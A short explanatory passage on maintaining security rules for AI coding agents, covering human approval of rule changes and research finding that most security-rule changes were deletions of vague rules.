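A model can still look for outdated wording in these rules and suggest corrections, but a person who knows the risk should approve any change. A lack of recent incidents isn't a reason to delete a rule, since the rule may have prevented them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi required his own approval for every change to a rule, skill or check, but let agents add to ordinary records freely.

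In Cai and colleagues' data, developers seldom changed security rules, but 61.9% of the changes were deletions. The researchers suggest that many of the rules were too vague to help, like "write secure code". They advise replacing such a rule with a security scanner or a more specific rule, such as "always use parameterized queries", which protects a database from malicious input. The replacement should be working before a team deletes the old rule.
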